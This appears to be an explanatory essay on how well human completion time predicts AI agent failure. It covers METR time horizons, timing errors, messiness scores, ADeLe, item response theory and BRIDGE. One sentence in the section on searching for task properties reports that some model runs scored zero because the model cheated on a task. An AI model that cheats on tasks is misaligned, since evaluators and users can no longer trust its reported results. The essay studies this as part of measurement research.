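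Some clicks miss because the agent takes time to think. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving, so its close button has moved by the time the agent decides to click it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) notes that most such agents choose each action from what they observed before or at the start of their reasoning. A person keeps watching the advertisement and closes it with hardly any thought.

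### Abilities that cost people no time

Seeing is the clearest example of something that takes people little time but that AI can fail at. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The visual questions typically took people about a minute. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The main problem was a misjudged position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers, and a miscount in 23%.

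In this test, the models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people did better on. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest kinds for people but among the hardest for the models.

More reasoning didn't help much on visual questions, either. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model got a whole set right on repeated tries. When they lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this rate fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by 3 points on visual ones.

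The selection of questions exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model got wrong. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On the harder images in *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, the models' accuracy at counting ranged from only 4.6% to 27.5%.

A freelancer sees at a glance that a wall in a 3D model is crooked, so noticing it adds very little to the recorded hours. A job that depends on seeing well can therefore have a short human completion time and still be hard for AI. This may partly explain why AI systems failed so many of the shorter design projects in the Remote Labor Index.

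### Learning how things are done

Both ways of predicting human time leave out learning. The keystroke-level model assumes a user who already knows the procedure, and Yin and colleagues had their participants memorize and practice each method before timing them. In real jobs, finding out how a system works can take longer than doing the task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, so a repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could take a contractor between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours.

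Researchers don't agree on whose time to use. METR timed newcomers on its main software tasks, but the human times for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repairs to real software, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. If newcomers to those projects also needed 5 to 18 times as long, using their times in METR's method would lengthen the resulting horizons by the same factor, without any change in what the AI systems can do.

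An AI system usually starts as a newcomer too, but it can read thousands of lines of code in seconds. If the context is written down, learning it adds many hours to a contractor's time but very little difficulty for the AI. Some context exists only in people's heads. A new employee gradually finds out, for example, that a client hates phone calls or that the March sales figures are wrong, but an AI system that has only the files can't learn this by reading faster. The time a person spends learning the context therefore doesn't, by itself, show how hard that learning is for an AI.

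Context can also be available but hard to recognize. In OSWorld 2.0's expense claim, the form requires employee details that are in an earlier report, and the agent has to realize it should look there. Agents did worst on tasks where they had to find information missing from the instructions or track it as it changed.

### Would thinking time alone predict AI failure better?

Subtracting typing, clicking and waiting from human time helps only if their share varies from task to task. If thinking always made up a quarter of human time, a task that took twice as long would also take twice as much thinking time. The success curve would have the same slope against either measure, and the horizon would be a quarter as long in thinking time.

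Suppose a fifteen-minute job includes 10 minutes of thinking and a four-hour job includes 20, because most of the extra time is spent typing. Total time doubles four times from the first job to the second, but thinking time doubles only once. If each doubling of thinking time lowers the log-odds of AI success by 0.6, each doubling of total time lowers them by only 0.15. A researcher who measured only total time would conclude that it hardly matters, even though thinking time predicts failure very well.

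Yin and colleagues came close to testing this idea. They ran four AI agents on their 18 office tasks and compared the agents' success at each mental step with the thinking time the researchers' model predicted for people. When a step involved deciding, extracting information or working out what to do next, agents succeeded less often as the predicted time rose. The relation was weaker for finding, computing and verifying. The study didn't compare thinking time with total completion time, so its results can't show which predicts failure better.

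The results suggest that total thinking time is a poor measure of difficulty for the agents. Hard computations slow people down the most, but the agents rarely failed at them. The agents often failed to find the right item on the screen, which takes people little time, and they were consistently poor at verifying. In one task, an agent used a spreadsheet formula to copy salaries between tables and didn't notice the resulting error. A job full of arithmetic would take people more thinking time than one full of quick checks, but the quick checks would probably be harder for these agents.

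A better measure might give each kind of work its own risk of failure. Ord's half-life formula extends naturally to this case:

$$P = 2^{-\sum_k t_k/h_k}$$

Here $t_k$ is the time a person spends on one kind of work, such as reading or deciding, and $h_k$ is the AI system's half-life for that kind of work. If the half-life were 30 minutes for deciding and checking, and the system never failed at the other parts of the two one-hour jobs, it would succeed on 79% of such interviews and 68% of such contracts.

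Estimating the half-lives would require a breakdown of human time for many more than 18 tasks, and AI results on the same tasks. Even then, the formula would leave out anything that adds no human time, such as whether a mistake triggers an error message. It would also assign almost no risk of failure to an ability like seeing, unless its half-life were very short, because people spend so few seconds on it. Counting the reasoning tokens a model writes is easier than timing people, but it measures the AI's effort, which may be divided quite differently from human time.

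## Could bad time data explain the weak links?

Human time may predict AI failure better than the results outside software suggest. METR timed people on most of its software tasks, but tests in other fields mostly rely on estimates or substitutes for measured times. Random errors in the times flatten a fitted curve, so a steep relation can look shallow. If that happened here, researchers should get better times before they give up on human time as a measure of difficulty.

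The results only partly support this defense. The link is strong on METR's software tasks, which have the best time data, and very weak on videos, for which METR had no human times. But LiveCodeBench has the steepest slope despite very rough times, and the Remote Labor Index shows no decline even though its hours come from the freelancers who did the work.

### Where the times come from

The table lists the main sources of human times, roughly from best to worst.

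| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed attempts | METR's software tasks | Few attempts per task, many of them failures |
| Workers' recollections | Freelancers' hours in the Remote Labor Index | Imperfect memory |
| Guesses by authors or raters | METR's untimed tasks, the MIT survey | Nobody did the task |
| Contest rules | The mock AIME | A limit for the whole exam, not a time per question |
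| Estimates by a language model | Anthropic's usage data | The same model also judges success |

METR measured some of these errors in March 2026. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4, so timing one person is only a little more accurate than an informed guess. Timing has a larger advantage when several people attempt the task, because their errors average out. With four attempts, the factor of 3 shrinks to about 1.7.

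Some estimates are much worse. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The contributor had recruited a tester, and METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. But leaving out every estimated task barely changed METR's long-term trend.

Even an accurately recorded time can be a poor measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain why 25-minute software tasks were barely harder for AI than 3-minute ones.

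Estimates can also be wrong by different amounts for short and long tasks, which stretches or compresses the time scale. For the easiest repairs in SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues converted the annotators' label of "under 15 minutes" into 3.9 minutes, but four contractors took between 8 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. For repairs labelled one to four hours, the converted estimate of 120 minutes was close to the measured 132. The two groups are therefore almost five doublings apart in estimated time but only two in measured time, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling of measured time would look like 0.24 per doubling of estimated time. This comparison rests on six tasks, and the annotators had in mind engineers who already knew the code. Overestimating short tasks would instead compress the scale and make a slope look steeper, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports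 that people working without AI overestimated how long easy tasks would take them.

### The mock AIME and the people who fail

METR's times for the mock AIME came almost entirely from assumptions. The exam has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who had taken it four times in high school, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the rest evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the times add up to 180 minutes, they range from about 5 to about 24 minutes.

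METR then adjusted these times for people who fail:

$$t_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{t}{s}$$

Here $t$ is the time an attempt takes and $s$ is the share of people who succeed. The result is the expected total time spent if people tried the question one after another until somebody solved it. Kwa assumed a contestant who gets about 10 questions right, roughly among the top 250 in the United States, and who has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. The last question's time therefore rose from 24 minutes to about four hours, and the range of times grew from fivefold to 49-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that range comes from the assumed failure rates. The mock AIME slope is therefore better evidence that AI fails on the questions people tend to get wrong than that it fails on the questions that take people longest.

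The adjustment addresses a real problem, because an average of successful attempts makes a task look short if only the fastest experts finish it. METR also stopped most attempts at about eight hours. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* points out that a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 100 hours could then get about the same recorded time as one that takes them 1 to 10. Kwa and colleagues expect that their times for long tasks, which people often failed more than half the time, are too short.

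They still didn't adjust the software times, because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. Some lacked the expertise or got bored, and the payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up quickly and moving on to a task they could finish.

Leaving out failures doesn't necessarily flatten the slope. For OSWorld, METR had only an overall human success rate of 72%, so it multiplied every time by 1.38, which lengthens the horizon but doesn't change the slope. Dividing each task's time by its own success rate could change it. If people fail most on tasks already recorded as long, this adjustment spreads the times further apart and makes the slope shallower. It makes the slope steeper when it moves hard tasks away from the short end. For example, a riddle that takes solvers two minutes but that only one person in ten solves would count as a 20-minute task.

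### How random errors flatten a slope

Some tasks recorded at eight hours really take two, and AI does better on them than on true eight-hour tasks. Some tasks recorded at half an hour also take two hours, and AI does worse on them than on true half-hour tasks. Both mistakes shrink the measured difference between short and long tasks. Statisticians call this attenuation, and for a straight-line fit it follows a simple formula:

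$$\beta_{\text{measured}} = \lambda\,\beta_{\text{true}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}$$

$V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the logarithms of the true times, and $V_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the errors on the same scale. The formula is only approximate for a logistic curve.

The same errors weaken the measured link much more when the tasks are similar in length. Suppose three tests each have a true slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and errors as large as those METR measured.

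| True range of task lengths | Measured slope, one timed attempt per task | Measured slope, estimated times |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 100-fold | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 100,000-fold, like METR's software tasks | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On the fivefold test, a link as strong as the one in software would fall below METR's minimum of 0.25. METR's own data show how easily this can happen. The contributor had tried the analysis on only the 32 most private of the original 170 tasks. A METR researcher replied that with so few tasks, it is hard to tell whether longer tasks are harder at all among those under one hour.

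Wrong answer keys can also hide a link between human completion time and model success, mainly for strong models, as they may have done on GPQA Diamond. METR gives an extreme case in which faulty tasks cap every score at 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Would the errors have to be 5.5-fold?

Mertens and colleagues at MIT tested whether random errors in their time data could explain the flat curve they found for occupational tasks. They started with the slope they had found in METR's data, −1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, and added random errors to their own raters' times. The slope flattened to −0.27, their result for occupational tasks, only when the typical (median) error reached a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large. For comparison, the typical error in METR's researchers' estimates is about a factor of 2.

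This calculation makes the flat curve look more secure than it is. It adds errors to the raters' times as if they were correct, but they already contain any errors the raters made. As a result, the simulated times cover a far wider range than the recorded ones. The middle 80% of the recorded times span a 50-fold range, and if some of that spread is error, the true range is narrower. In a rough calculation that keeps the recorded spread fixed, a much smaller typical error, a factor of about 2.4, would be enough to explain the flat curve. The middle 80% of the tasks would then truly differ only sevenfold in length, which seems narrow for a survey of jobs from across the economy, although an error of that size is not implausible.

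If the errors in the raters' time estimates were as large as those of METR's researchers, the true slope would be about 0.15 per doubling, nearly twice the measured 0.08. If a fifth of the raters' verdicts were also wrong, the true slope would be about 0.28, slightly above METR's minimum but still less than half the software average. Measurement error could therefore explain a good part of the shallow slope on occupational tasks, though probably not all of it.

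Attenuation may also explain why the slope was even flatter, at −0.17, when the researchers compared tasks within the same occupation. That comparison removes some of the real differences in task length but none of the raters' errors.

### How much METR's own results move

Errors in the times affect METR's software results too, especially for the strongest models. These models succeed on nearly all the short tasks, so their curves depend on the long ones, most of which have only estimated times. The longest recorded times are also likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high.

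In a March 2026 note, METR estimated the effect of noise in the times by adding more, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. With this correction, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose by 9%. Together these changes imply that the slope rose from about 0.41 to 0.54 per doubling. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon from 0% to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons.

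Other reasonable choices changed the results by similar amounts. Using different curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any modelling choice.

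Timing errors can also look like real differences in difficulty. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed the software results with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, but it treated the human times as exact. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon on randomly chosen tasks at 0.8 minutes, while METR had estimated 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that errors in the estimated times probably made the differences in difficulty look larger than they were. The statistician's model, which handled timed and estimated tasks separately, gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

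### People also fail more often on long tasks

According to the blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR's fitted curve for people's success rate falls from 50% on 98-minute tasks to 22% on 16-hour tasks, a slope of 0.38 in log-odds per doubling of task length. One might expect the 50% point to be at about eight hours, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

The post argues that AI's success rate should be compared with people's at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%. By that standard, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. The point where the human and AI curves cross is unreliable when their slopes are similar. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, and its curve crossed the human one at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people had succeeded on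 half of the 16-hour tasks, the curves would have crossed at 36 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human horizon artificially low because of the payment scheme, so neither figure is a good estimate of the task length at which AI matches people.

The human curve supports one step in the case for human time, since people fail more often on software tasks that take them longer. It also suggests another reason for flat curves elsewhere. If judges expect only what people usually deliver, and people deliver worse work on long tasks, the standard falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58 on METR's tasks, but its odds of success relative to people's fell by only 0.20 per doubling on the logarithmic scale. The MIT raters, who had to imagine a manager's reaction, may have lowered their standard for long tasks in this way.

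### Which weak links could be measurement errors?

On video questions, poor measurement could explain all of the weakness, because nobody has tested human time there. On GPQA Diamond, the narrow range of times and a few wrong answer keys could hide a slope as steep as the one in software. The contest mathematics results show a clear slope, so there is no weak link to explain, although much of their time scale is assumed. For unsolved mathematics problems, the times are guesses that even the mathematicians who made them distrust, so a link of any strength would mean little. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude's errors could have flattened the slope or created part of it.

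The Remote Labor Index results are the hardest to explain by bad time data. Random errors can shrink a slope, but they can't remove it unless they are much larger than the real differences in length. The freelancers' hours can't be that noisy, because they have a correlation of 0.785 with the prices of the projects. If the errors in the hours are unrelated to price, $\lambda$ must be at least $0.785^2$, or 0.62. This bound would be too high if slow freelancers also charged more for the same job. With a $\lambda$ of 0.62, a true slope of 0.6 would appear as 0.37, which is hard to reconcile with success rates that stay flat or rise slightly. A true slope of 0.25 could appear as only 0.15, and 38 successes are too few to rule that out. Timing errors could therefore be hiding a weak link between project length and AI failure, but probably not one as strong as in software.

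## Which other properties of a task predict AI failure?

Inaccurate human times can't fully explain why AI succeeds at some tasks and fails at others of similar length. Even on METR's software tasks, GPT-5's results varied widely among those that take people about two hours. If researchers could record the properties that separate its successes from its failures before any AI tries the tasks, they could use them to predict failure, alongside human time or in place of it.

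### What a measure of difficulty has to do

A property of tasks is useful for tracking AI progress if it meets four criteria. It must be measurable before an AI attempts the task. It must be interpretable, so that people can roughly guess its value for an unfamiliar task. AI progress measured against it must follow a stable trend. It must also be sufficient, meaning that once researchers know its value, nothing else about the task improves their prediction of AI success.

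On software tasks, human time does reasonably well on the first three tests, although it gets harder to measure as tasks get longer. Sufficiency is the weak point. It requires that

$$D = f(t) + \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is a task's difficulty for AI, $t$ is its human completion time, and $\varepsilon$ is leftover variation that no other property of the task can predict.

Suppose an AI system can repair a program so that it passes a given set of tests, but fails to make a confusing settings page easier to use, and each task takes a human two hours. Human time could still be sufficient, because the formula allows for random differences between tasks. But if the system succeeds on 70% of clean two-hour tasks and only 30% of vague ones, human time is not sufficient, because knowing that a task is vague improves the prediction.

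This affects the horizon as well as individual predictions. Suppose 90% of the two-hour tasks in a benchmark are clean, but only half of those in a real job are. The system would succeed on 66% of the benchmark's two-hour tasks and 50% of the job's. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its horizon would be about 4.3 hours on the benchmark and two hours on the job. A benchmark with only clean tasks couldn't reveal this problem, so testing whether completion time is enough to predict AI failure requires tasks that resemble real work.

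One response is to record a portfolio of properties for every task. It could include human time, the wages of the people who did the work, the calendar time a similar job takes in a real company, what a client would pay, and how much information a person had to give an AI system when they did the task together. Researchers could check which properties predict failure, then look at the tasks they still predict badly for clues about what to record next. (Price alone did poorly on SWE-Lancer's freelance programming jobs.)

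A portfolio of eight properties is harder to interpret than a single number, because most people have some idea what a two-hour task is but little intuition for a list of eight numbers. It would also be hard to tell whether a benchmark's mix of tasks matched real work on all eight. And a forecast that uses more properties can more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

### Messiness

METR's messiness score is an early attempt to measure a second property alongside human time. Kwa and colleagues gave each task one point for each of 16 signs of messiness. For example, a task got a point if an early mistake could permanently lower the score, if the agent had no easy way to check its answer, or if an opponent would exploit the agent's weaknesses. Tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would get between 9 and 15.

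Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with the rate that human time predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that human time did not explain. For a system with a 50% chance of success and a slope of 0.6, doubling the human time lowers that chance by about 15 percentage points, which is about the same effect as two extra points of messiness.

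In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function, and every query counted against the agent. An agent that can't test its guesses freely has trouble telling whether they are right, which is the kind of difficulty the score is meant to capture.

The true effect of messiness could be smaller than the score suggests. Kwa and colleagues chose signs of messiness that they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the relation. The relation may also be weaker for much older or newer models. But the effect could also be larger than it looks, because longer tasks tended to be messier and the suite had very few short, messy ones. A curve based on human time alone therefore already includes some of the effect of messiness.

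The linear estimate also can't extend to much messier work. Writing a research paper scores 15 points for messiness, almost 12 above the average, which would lower the success rate by 96 percentage points. The score shows that human time alone is unlikely to be enough to predict AI failure, even on METR's fairly clean software tasks, but it can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would succeed at writing papers.

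### A search that found almost nothing

An analyst later tried to identify which properties matter in METR's longer tasks, with little success. GPT-5.4 entered each task's computer environment with the same tools an agent would have and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent could easily check its score, whether it could undo its mistakes, whether the task needed a new idea, and whether the task was similar to those that AI companies train on. The analyst then compared the answers with how far four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, fell short of or exceeded the success rate predicted from human time.

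The analyst had registered the most promising explanations in advance, to avoid picking whichever fit the data. One combined two popular ideas, that AI does best when it can easily check its progress and when the task needs no new ideas. The three leading explanations had small effects with wide uncertainty, and one effect was in the wrong direction. The only property that stood out in a broader set was whether models could solve a task by combining known approaches. They did somewhat better on such tasks, but the effect was barely significant on one of three statistical measures.

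This is weak evidence that the popular explanations are wrong. Nearly all the tasks were software tasks that a computer can grade, so they varied less than tasks in general. Some of the questions were vague, most were too nuanced for a yes or no answer, and the analyst checked only a limited number of GPT-5.4's ratings. Errors in the human times would also add noise to the results, and so would runs that scored zero because a model cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. The analyst still thinks that AI does best on tasks that resemble its training and allow gradual improvement.

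The result is also compatible with METR's messiness score, which could predict success fairly well even if each of its 16 signs had only a small effect. If the signs were independent and equally important, each would account for only about 1.6% of the leftover variation. That is a correlation of about 0.13, which is usually indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 150 tasks. Finding out which signs matter would take many more tasks, or tasks that differ more from one another.

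### Rating the abilities a task requires

*ADeLe* describes a method that uses the same scales to rate what a task requires and what a model can do. Researchers at Microsoft, Princeton University and the Universitat Politècnica de València defined 18 abilities, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. Each task gets a score from 0 to 5 for how much of each ability it needs. An olympiad proof, for example, scores much higher on quantitative reasoning than simple arithmetic does.

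The researchers then ran 15 language models on many rated tasks. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These scores are similar to time horizons, but each model has 18 of them, one per ability, and they are not measured in hours.

The profiles could explain why two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 4 for reasoning and 2 for legal knowledge. One two-hour task requires level 3 reasoning and almost no legal knowledge, and another requires level 1 reasoning and level 4 legal knowledge. The model will probably succeed on the first task and fail on the second, a difference that a single time horizon couldn't predict.

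According to Microsoft, the method predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B would succeed on unfamiliar tasks. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed, since always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks.

The ratings also showed that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it requires. Some tests of logical reasoning also depend heavily on specialized knowledge, and the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a harder one. Recording only a task's field, such as law or mathematics, would therefore miss much of what makes it difficult.

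### Predicting success from the task and the agent

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which coding tasks an agent would fail. They began with item response theory, which needs results from agents that have already attempted a task, so they trained a linear model to predict the difficulty of new tasks from a description of each one.

A language model rated each task on 15 questions, such as how easy it is to verify a solution and how much specialized knowledge the task requires. Another model turned the task's text into a long list of numbers that reflect its content. That text included the problem statement, the existing code, the tests that a solution must pass, and a correct solution.

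They also split an agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - b)$$

Here $b$ is the task's difficulty. The split lets the researchers predict the results of a new pairing of model and scaffold if they have seen each one separately. It can't predict the results of an entirely new model.

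The table shows how well the predictions separated successes from failures on tasks left out of the training data. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Coding benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | With task descriptions | With difficulty estimated from all results |
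|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Predictions based on the descriptions closed 30% to 54% of the gap between knowing nothing about a task and knowing how agents had done on it. Predictions were worse when a whole benchmark was left out of the training data. In that case, those based on the language model's ratings scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. The properties that make coding tasks hard therefore carry over only partly to other coding benchmarks.

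These comparisons don't show how much the descriptions would add to human time as a predictor. A language model given a long solution that touches many files may mostly be detecting that the task is long. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) predicts in the reverse direction, from AI results to human time. To test whether human time is enough on its own, researchers would have to add the descriptions to a model that already includes human time and see whether the predictions improve.

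Some of the descriptions would also be hard to get for other kinds of work. On GSO, where agents have to make programs faster, leaving the correct solution out of the language model's ratings lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.73. A coding benchmark has a correct solution because someone has already done the work, but an unsolved mathematics problem doesn't have one, and a market analysis has neither a correct solution nor a set of tests.

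### What the work costs

Another proposal is to replace human time with the combined cost of human and AI labor:

$$C = \text{hourly wage} \times \text{hours} + \text{spending on AI}$$

In an invented example, an analyst who earns $100 an hour prepares the same report with different tools.

| Tools | Human labor | AI spending | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 hours, $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
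| This year's AI | 6 hours, $600 | $40 | $640 |
| Next year's AI | 2 hours, $200 | $30 | $230 |

Measuring tasks by cost instead of time would make human baselines easier to collect, because people could use their usual AI tools. It is hard to persuade them to spend days on a task without those tools. Cost also captures teamwork, since it includes the wages of everyone who writes, reviews or hands over the work. And it accounts for differences in skill. An expert who needs 5 hours at $200 an hour and a junior colleague who needs 20 hours at $50 an hour both cost $1,000.

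As AI gets cheaper and better, the cost of a task falls even if the task stays the same. The cost of the report in the example falls from $640 to $230 in a year, so a system that could do just this kind of report would appear to have got worse. Correcting for the price of AI wouldn't be enough, because most of the saving comes from the analyst handing over more of the work. The proposed remedy is to keep separate sets of tasks priced at different times, such as mid-2026 and early 2027. Researchers could price some tasks in both periods to connect the two scales.

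A more basic objection is that the combined cost already depends on what AI can do. Suppose two jobs would each cost $2,000 without AI. If AI can do nearly all of one and none of the other, their combined costs might be $50 and $2,000. The combined cost would then predict AI failure very well, but largely because an AI system had already tried both jobs. It could still help predict how the next system will do, but researchers can't record it before any AI attempt.

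The cost of having a person do a task is their time multiplied by their wage, so it adds only wage differences to what completion time already measures. The cost of running AI may not add much either. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what it would cost to pay an expert about $144 an hour for the same work.

The calendar time a large team would need is another alternative to one person's working time. Unlike solo time, it would distinguish long chains of dependent steps from sets of independent ones. Fifty clerks could sort the 500 customer letters in about ten minutes, but a team would save much less time on a proof. Dividing up a project can itself be a large task, however. Splitting six months of work so that no one needs to understand the whole might take two months.

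### Which of these work outside software?

ADeLe has the best evidence beyond software, because its tasks cover many kinds of reasoning and knowledge. But its published accuracy is for language models on benchmark tasks, which doesn't show that the same ratings would predict whether an agent can produce a usable 3D model or do a week of market research. Microsoft describes extending the method to images and robots as a next step.

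METR's messiness score, the search for individual properties and Ge and colleagues' predictions all rely on software or closely related tasks. Combined cost is still only a proposal. Even the evidence that human time isn't enough to predict AI failure is therefore more detailed for software, where human time works best, than for fields where it works badly.

Researchers could start to fill this gap with existing data by rating the Remote Labor Index's projects on whether the work is visual, whether the brief is complete, and whether an agent can check its own output. But a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten successes per property, so Claude Fable 5's 38 successes would be enough to test only three or four properties. The MIT survey has far more data, but its prompts left out much of what makes real jobs messy. A better test would need several hundred complete professional jobs,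 with human times and ratings recorded before any AI system attempts them.

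## Can difficulty be read from AI results instead of human time?

Collecting human times and ratings for several hundred professional jobs would be slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to estimate each task's difficulty from the results of AI systems attempting it. Item response theory does this without human times, but its difficulty ratings aren't in hours.

### From results to difficulty

Written in log-odds, the two-parameter formula of item response theory is

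$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta - b)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, and $a$ is the task's discrimination. In an invented example, three models each attempt four tasks, repeating each task many times.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Difficulty $b$ | Discrimination $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo in a program | 73% | 88% | 95% | −2 | 1 |
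| Reconcile a month's accounts | 27% | 50% | 73% | 0 | 1 |
| Find the flaw in a contract | 12% | 27% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Write a slogan that a judge prefers | 45% | 50% | 55% | 0 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the success rates. On the accounts, the log-odds of success are −1 for model A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The log-odds of neighboring models also differ by 1 on the typo and the contract, so the models are evenly spaced in ability. If we set model B's ability at 0 and the gap between neighbors at 1, A's ability is −1 and C's is 1. A task's difficulty is the ability at which a model would succeed half the time. Model C would succeed half the time on the contract, so the contract's difficulty is 1.

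On the slogan, the log-odds rise by only 0.2 from one model to the next, perhaps because the result depends mostly on the judge's taste. The slogan is as difficult as the accounts, but results on it are much weaker evidence of which model is better.

Models don't all have to attempt the same tasks. If a fourth model tries only the accounts and succeeds 88% of the time, its ability is 2, and the formula predicts it would find the flaw in the contract 73% of the time. But if every model always fails a task, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results.

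### Converting difficulty into hours

In *BRIDGE* (February 2026), Liu and colleagues estimated difficulties this way and then converted them into human time. They combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-benchVerified, the hacking contests in Cybench, the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, and GDPval. They had results for about half of the possible model-task pairs.

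They then used METR's tasks, which come with human times, to fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time $h$:

$$\log h = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}$$

Difficulty estimated only from the AI results accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This is good evidence for human time as a measure of difficulty in software, because the estimates don't assume that longer tasks are harder, as METR's logistic fit does.

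The wide range of METR's tasks helps raise the fit, though. If the tasks were spread evenly over nearly 17 doublings of human time, a fit of 81% would still leave a typical error of about a factor of 4 in the estimated time of a single task.

Liu and colleagues checked the conversion on tasks they hadn't used to fit the line. On Cybench, 92.3% of their estimates were between half and twice the time of the first people to solve the task, but the estimates explained only 45% of the variation in those times. Most of the tested tasks therefore seem to have taken people similar amounts of time. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, guessing the same typical time for every task would have put about 80% of the guesses within a factor of two. The researchers left out tasks that no model solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would be unreliable,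 and this probably removed many of the longest ones.

The estimates for SWE-bench Verified rose in the same order as the annotators' time categories and matched them better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. MLE-bench has no human times to compare with, but its estimates were at least plausible, since the estimated time for winning a competition medal was much longer than for submitting a valid entry.

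### What happens with office work

GDPval is the only one of the five benchmarks that mostly covers work outside software and related fields. BRIDGE most often estimates that a GDPval task takes between 4 and 15 minutes. The professionals who wrote the public tasks reported a median of 5 hours, which is 20 to 75 times as long. Even the lower median of 2.3 hours in *Joules-to-GDP* would be at least nine times BRIDGE's estimate. Liu and colleagues treated GDPval as a benchmark without exact human times, so they didn't report this comparison.

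Lenient grading may explain part of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro scored each deliverable from 1 to 5 without seeing the expert's version, and a 4 counted as a success. If it scored too generously, the tasks would look easier than they are, and BRIDGE would estimate shorter human times for them. Office tasks may also be easier for AI than software tasks that take people equally long. In either case, BRIDGE's estimate is the time people would need for a *software* task that is equally difficult for AI. In a summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues list only software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning as examples of work for which the estimates are accurate.

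The method therefore can't make human time a usable measure of difficulty in fields where human times haven't been measured. Music transcription, for example, is quick for a professional but hard for AI, so BRIDGE would rate it as a long task. A graph of AI success against BRIDGE's estimated times would slope downwards in any field, because the estimates are calculated from AI failures. The steepness of the slope is therefore no evidence that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

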